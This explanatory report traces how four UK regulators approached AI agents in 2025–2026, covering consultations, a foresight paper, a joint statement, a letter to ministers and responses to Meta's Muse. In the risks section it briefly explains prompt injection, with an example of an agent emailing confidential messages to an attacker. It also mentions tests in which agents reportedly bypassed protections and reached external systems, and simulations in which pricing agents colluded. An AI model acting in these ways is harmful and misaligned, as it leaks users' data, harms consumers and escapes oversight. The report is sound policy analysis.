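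The forum suggested that it may not be efficient to leave consumers to manage these risks alone, since they may lack the interest or understanding that consent requests depend on. This is a sensible starting point but not yet a policy. The call imposes no duties, and the forum said it would not give advice or guidance in reply. It planned discussions later in the year and said the responses might inform future events, including a Responsible AI Forum in 2027, but it did not commit to publishing them. Firms have reason to word their responses carefully, because the forum is not a separate legal entity and anything they send to it counts as information given to all four regulators.

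### The regulators as users of AI

The regulators have also been learning to use generative AI themselves. Over the year to June 2026 they held six sessions to compare their experience, and the DRCF (2026) summarised these on 24 June. One unnamed regulator had built a system that searches approved documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. This makes invented answers less likely but does not eliminate them. Several regulators had also begun to test AI tools by marking each answer as a pass or a fail against a reference answer, but the forum did not publish any scores.

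The FCA ran a pilot to test whether language models could find "sludge", website design that makes it hard for customers to do things such as cancel a subscription. Staff normally check for this by clicking through each site. The models could simulate different kinds of customer and check many sites quickly, but they sometimes misinterpreted web pages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results. The FCA concluded that people still had to review the output. Those reviewers may trust the models' answers too readily, a danger the four regulators described in 2022.

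The CMA has built an AI agent that works through online purchases as a customer would, looking for possible breaches of consumer law such as drip pricing, where a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges during checkout. According to the forum, the tool helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others. Opening an investigation does not establish that a business broke the law. No other document discussed here has as clear a link to enforcement, but the CMA developed the tool and acted under its own powers, and the forum did not claim that its sessions led to any of the cases.

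## Joint positions on AI agents

In October 2025 the forum asked firms for their views on AI agents. Thirteen months later its members wrote to ministers complaining that some firms were about to launch agents without having talked to all the relevant regulators. The forum wrote the early documents in its own name and they had no policy status, while the four regulators issued the later ones themselves.

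### The call for views

The forum opened its consultation on agentic AI on 10 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum closes inquiry into Agentic AI regulatory challenges*. The consultation was part of the Thematic Innovation Hub's first series. In its *Call for Views* (2025), the forum invited developers, firms using agents, lawyers, academics and civil society groups to reply by 6 November.

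In one reply, the CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the forum to seek legal clarity from established principles and to avoid artificial distinctions between fast-changing technologies. It also wanted regulators not to use their discretion in ways that complicated agentic AI. The regulators did later rely on established law, but they presented it as a warning rather than the reassurance the CCIA had wanted.

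The forum published its conclusions from the series in April 2026. It said that firms found data protection law time-consuming, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular wanted guidance. *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (MLex, 2026) reports that firms also asked for coordination between regulators and for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum suggested that developers could release new capabilities in stages so that others could monitor them in real time.

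Jones's remarks on agents were mostly about how the regulators would work with industry. Before the forum published its main paper on agents, she spoke of "a shared ambition to create a regulatory environment that supports responsible innovation", according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*. She added that this environment should drive growth, promote trust and protect people. In April 2026, two weeks after the paper came out, MLex quoted her as wanting industry feedback to inform and support regulators' policymaking. She did not take a position in either remark on who should be liable when an agent makes a mistake.

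### The foresight paper

The DRCF's horizon-scanning team wrote *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026. The team used the replies to the call for views, desk research, imagined future scenarios and workshops with the regulators' specialists. The forum intended the paper to encourage debate and said it did not indicate any member's current or future policy.

It defined AI agents as increasingly autonomous services that can directly affect the real world, and agentic AI as systems of such agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives. An agent uses information to carry out a plan of several steps, often by operating other software, so a chatbot that only looks up information is not an agent. For example, the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. The definition can also include systems other than language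 models, such as a recommender system that takes in data, makes decisions and acts on them. The forum did not try to agree a common definition for all four regulators.

The paper divides an agentic system into layers. The technical core consists of the agents and the communication channels between them. The external environment around it, where the agents' actions take effect, includes other software, people and physical objects. The system may also have an interface through which people set goals and supervise. Each agent has a similar structure, with a core that can plan, use tools and remember earlier actions. People can supervise an agent through its interface or by checking what it has done, for instance in a log.

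The forum also described five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a single request, such as summarising a document, with no memory or external action |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and uses approved tools such as a calendar, but leaves execution to the user |
| Operator | Completes a defined task once authorised, such as submitting an expense claim, and handles routine problems |
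| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help |

In March 2026 the forum placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That assessment was soon out of date, as by October the ICO was making enquiries about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems. The forum's paper already contained signs of rapid progress. In the original study of GAIA, a test of tasks that are simple for people, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% and people scored 92%. Several leading systems had since reached the mid-to-high 80s, although the forum cautioned that developers can improve a score by repeatedly practising on the same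 test.

The levels correspond to what firms had asked for in the consultation, but a paper without policy status could not attach rules to them.

#### Risks and safeguards

The forum thought agents would increase some familiar risks of AI and create some new ones. Agents may need access to large amounts of personal data and may share it with other agents and outside tools. Their decisions can be hard to explain or contest, especially where several agents interact. They are also more exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the AI reads. A chatbot that follows such instructions may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's email could send confidential messages to the attacker. Agents could also make fraud and manipulation more effective through highly personalised persuasion.

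The forum treated the "bundling" of actions as specific to agents. A shopping agent might collect personal data, compare products, accept the seller's terms, pay and share the buyer's details with a courier almost at once. The buyer would not experience these as separate decisions, so it may be unclear what they agreed to and when the agent should have checked with them. Another emerging risk is that people let the agent decide what to buy. Sellers might then compete to get the agent to select them instead of offering the best product or price, and the company behind the agent could steer customers towards its commercial partners.

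Agents that set prices might also collude. In simulations, agents based on language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The forum acknowledged that this evidence did not come from real markets, but thought it justified caution in using agents for pricing.

Several companies may contribute to a single agent, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The forum suggested that model developers could build tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, that system providers could adapt these tools to particular risks, and that firms using the agents could oversee and report on them in operation. It recommended setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval, limiting personal data to what the task requires, and disclosing commercial arrangements that might influence an agent's choices. *The DRCF's quiet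 warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, compares agents to employees who should receive information only on a "need-to-know basis".

Human approval is the hardest of these safeguards to get right. An agent saves little time if a person must confirm every step, but a person who confirms only the final payment may miss an unsuitable choice made earlier. People may also approve too readily, as the regulators warned in 2022. The forum wanted people to be able to intervene in significant decisions, which requires giving them enough time and information to say no.

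### One purchase and four regulators

The paper's main example is an assistant that a large UK retailer provides for its customers. It can recommend products, place orders within spending limits, apply discounts and start refunds. It can read customers' purchase histories and connects to payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers. Suppose a customer asks for a fridge that is out of stock. The assistant recommends a different one, offers store credit and insurance, and places the order.

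The ICO would ask whether the retailer had properly told the customer how it uses their data. It would also look at the credit decision. If the assistant makes that decision alone, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. The ICO was already revising its guidance on such decisions because Parliament had changed the law.

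The offer of credit and insurance could fall under FCA regulation. Depending on what the assistant does, the retailer might need FCA authorisation, and the Consumer Duty might require it to deliver good outcomes and avoid foreseeable harm. These requirements depend on the financial service involved, not the technology.

The CMA would mainly ask whether the contract terms were fair, whether the assistant gave the customer clear information and whether it obstructed a refund. The CMA published guidance for businesses on 9 March 2026, three weeks before the forum's paper. SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that the same consumer law applies whether a business deals with customers through people or AI agents. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects staff to review regularly how agents handle marketing, prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct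 problems promptly. The retailer's assistant also exchanges information with a pricing agent, and this exchange could raise competition concerns if it led to collusion with other retailers.

Ofcom's role is less certain. The DRCF suggested the assistant might check other shops' websites to compare prices or find an alternative to the missing fridge. Searching more than one website or database could make it a search service under the Online Safety Act. The provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content or content harmful to children. But the forum had specified that this assistant did not offer general search or comparison across other retailers' sites, so it is an awkward example of a service Ofcom would regulate. The forum added that whether the Act applies depends on the facts of each case.

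These duties overlap but do not obviously conflict in this purchase. The retailer can explain its use of data, check whether it needs authorisation and offer fair terms all at once. The regulators' aims would be harder to reconcile if the retailer wanted to identify vulnerable customers. The FCA may expect a financial firm to do this and to monitor how its customers fare, which could require more personal information, while the ICO expects the firm to use no more than it needs. A joint answer on how much personal information is enough would help the retailer more than a list of the four regimes.

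### From the joint statement to the letter

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, about recent tests of agents. It had not found any of the companies in breach over the tests, and its enquiries were continuing. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Ten of the largest foundation model developers had also made or promised changes to how they protected personal data.

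The four regulators issued their joint statement on personal AI agents on 30 October. These products act for an individual, for example by buying things or dealing with companies. According to the DRCF, the regulators described the work each was doing, how existing law applied and how they would cooperate as more people used such agents.

The regulators said the relevant rules include those on competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security. They also said an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". Both points appear in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which cites a report by the trade publication CIO.

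The forum had used very similar words about responsibility in its March paper. In October the regulators made the point in their own names, so firms could no longer treat it as part of a discussion document, but this created no new legal duty. It is also not always obvious which organisation has deployed a personal agent. In the fridge example the retailer clearly deployed the agent, but if a customer's own agent orders the wrong fridge, the fault could lie with the agent's provider, the customer's instructions or the shop's product description.

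The next document was a letter to ministers dated 16 November. The DRCF (2026) lists the recipients as the Chancellor; the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport; the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; and the Minister for AI. KBY Technologies, drawing on summaries by the newsletter Resultsense and the legal news service LexisNexis, reports that the letter came from the heads of the four regulators, not from Jones.

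The regulators acknowledged that some firms had engaged early and constructively, but wrote that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). For example, a firm might have consulted the ICO about privacy without asking the FCA whether its agent needed authorisation.

The regulators saw potential benefits, especially from agents that help people save money on everyday purchases. But they questioned how well the public understood the technology and named three risks that firms should address:

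- fraud and scams
- sharing personal data in ways users would not expect
- misleading recommendations, decisions or information

The regulators expected firms to meet their legal obligations before launch, including checking whether they needed authorisation or registration. They also expected firms to keep users in control, explain the particular risks of agents and avoid disrupting the systems their agents connect to. Firms were to assess later changes to the product in the same way and keep talking to the regulators after launch. The regulators said they would not hesitate to use their powers.

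They also said that banks, telecoms firms and other companies that make commercial arrangements with agent providers keep their obligations to customers who act through an agent. This leaves open whether a business has to deal with customers' agents at all. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, while Walmart admits them through its own gateway, according to a report in The Register that KBY Technologies cites.

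Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ICO, the CMA and the FCA issued warnings within hours. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said it had already told Meta that people using Muse needed to really understand what happened to their personal data and have real control over it. At least the ICO had therefore been in contact with Meta in advance, but his statement does not show when that contact began or whether Meta had been as open with the other regulators.

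The FCA's main follow-up, published that week, was *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from needing authorisation. This warning is more specific than the joint letter's general request to check, and the FCA, unlike the forum, can act on it.

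### The limits of existing law

It makes sense for the regulators to start with existing law, because consumers need protection from misleading prices whether a person or an AI agent quotes them, and firms can begin to comply without waiting for Parliament. But a law that applies to agents may not adequately address every problem they cause, and the regulators' own work includes several caveats.

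The ICO acknowledged in October, according to Neely, that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it was raising this problem with the government. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agentic AI to help it write the guidance and statutory code it had already planned for 2026/27. The call closed only days before Meta launched its agent, Muse, so the ICO could not have made much use of the evidence before the launch.

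The scope of FCA regulation is also under review. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, recommended that it examine whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which more people were using to make decisions about money, need to come under financial regulation (The News International, *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules*, 2026). Under the November expectations, some agent providers will need authorisation, but the recommendation shows that the FCA had not settled how far its rules should reach.

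Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act depend on whether an agent operates as a search service or lets users share content with one another. In a March paper, the DRCF wrote that Ofcom was still exploring whether it needed to change its telecoms rules to protect customers or help them benefit from AI. Compliance will be more complicated for firms that sell agents abroad. According to the law firm Ashurst, the forum noted in the same paper that the UK's approach was moving further from the EU's AI Act and that this would greatly affect how companies operating in both comply.

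Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, welcomed the joint statement and the letter but pointed out that the regulators were mainly concerned with consumers. To his knowledge, no senior figure in government had published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. Loosemore argued that the rules for such agents should not simply follow those for online shopping, because public services are universal and mistakes can have profound consequences. He thought that if the government waited, large technology companies would set the terms in their own interests.

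This is a fair criticism of ministers, though the ICO's remit includes the public sector, so data protection law would apply if a department processed personal data that an agent had submitted. That law would leave many practical questions open. If an agent entered the wrong income on a benefit claim, the department would need to decide whether to treat the error as the claimant's own, how to correct the payment and whether to let that agent submit claims again. The four regulators can advise on parts of this, but the government is responsible for the rules on claiming benefits.
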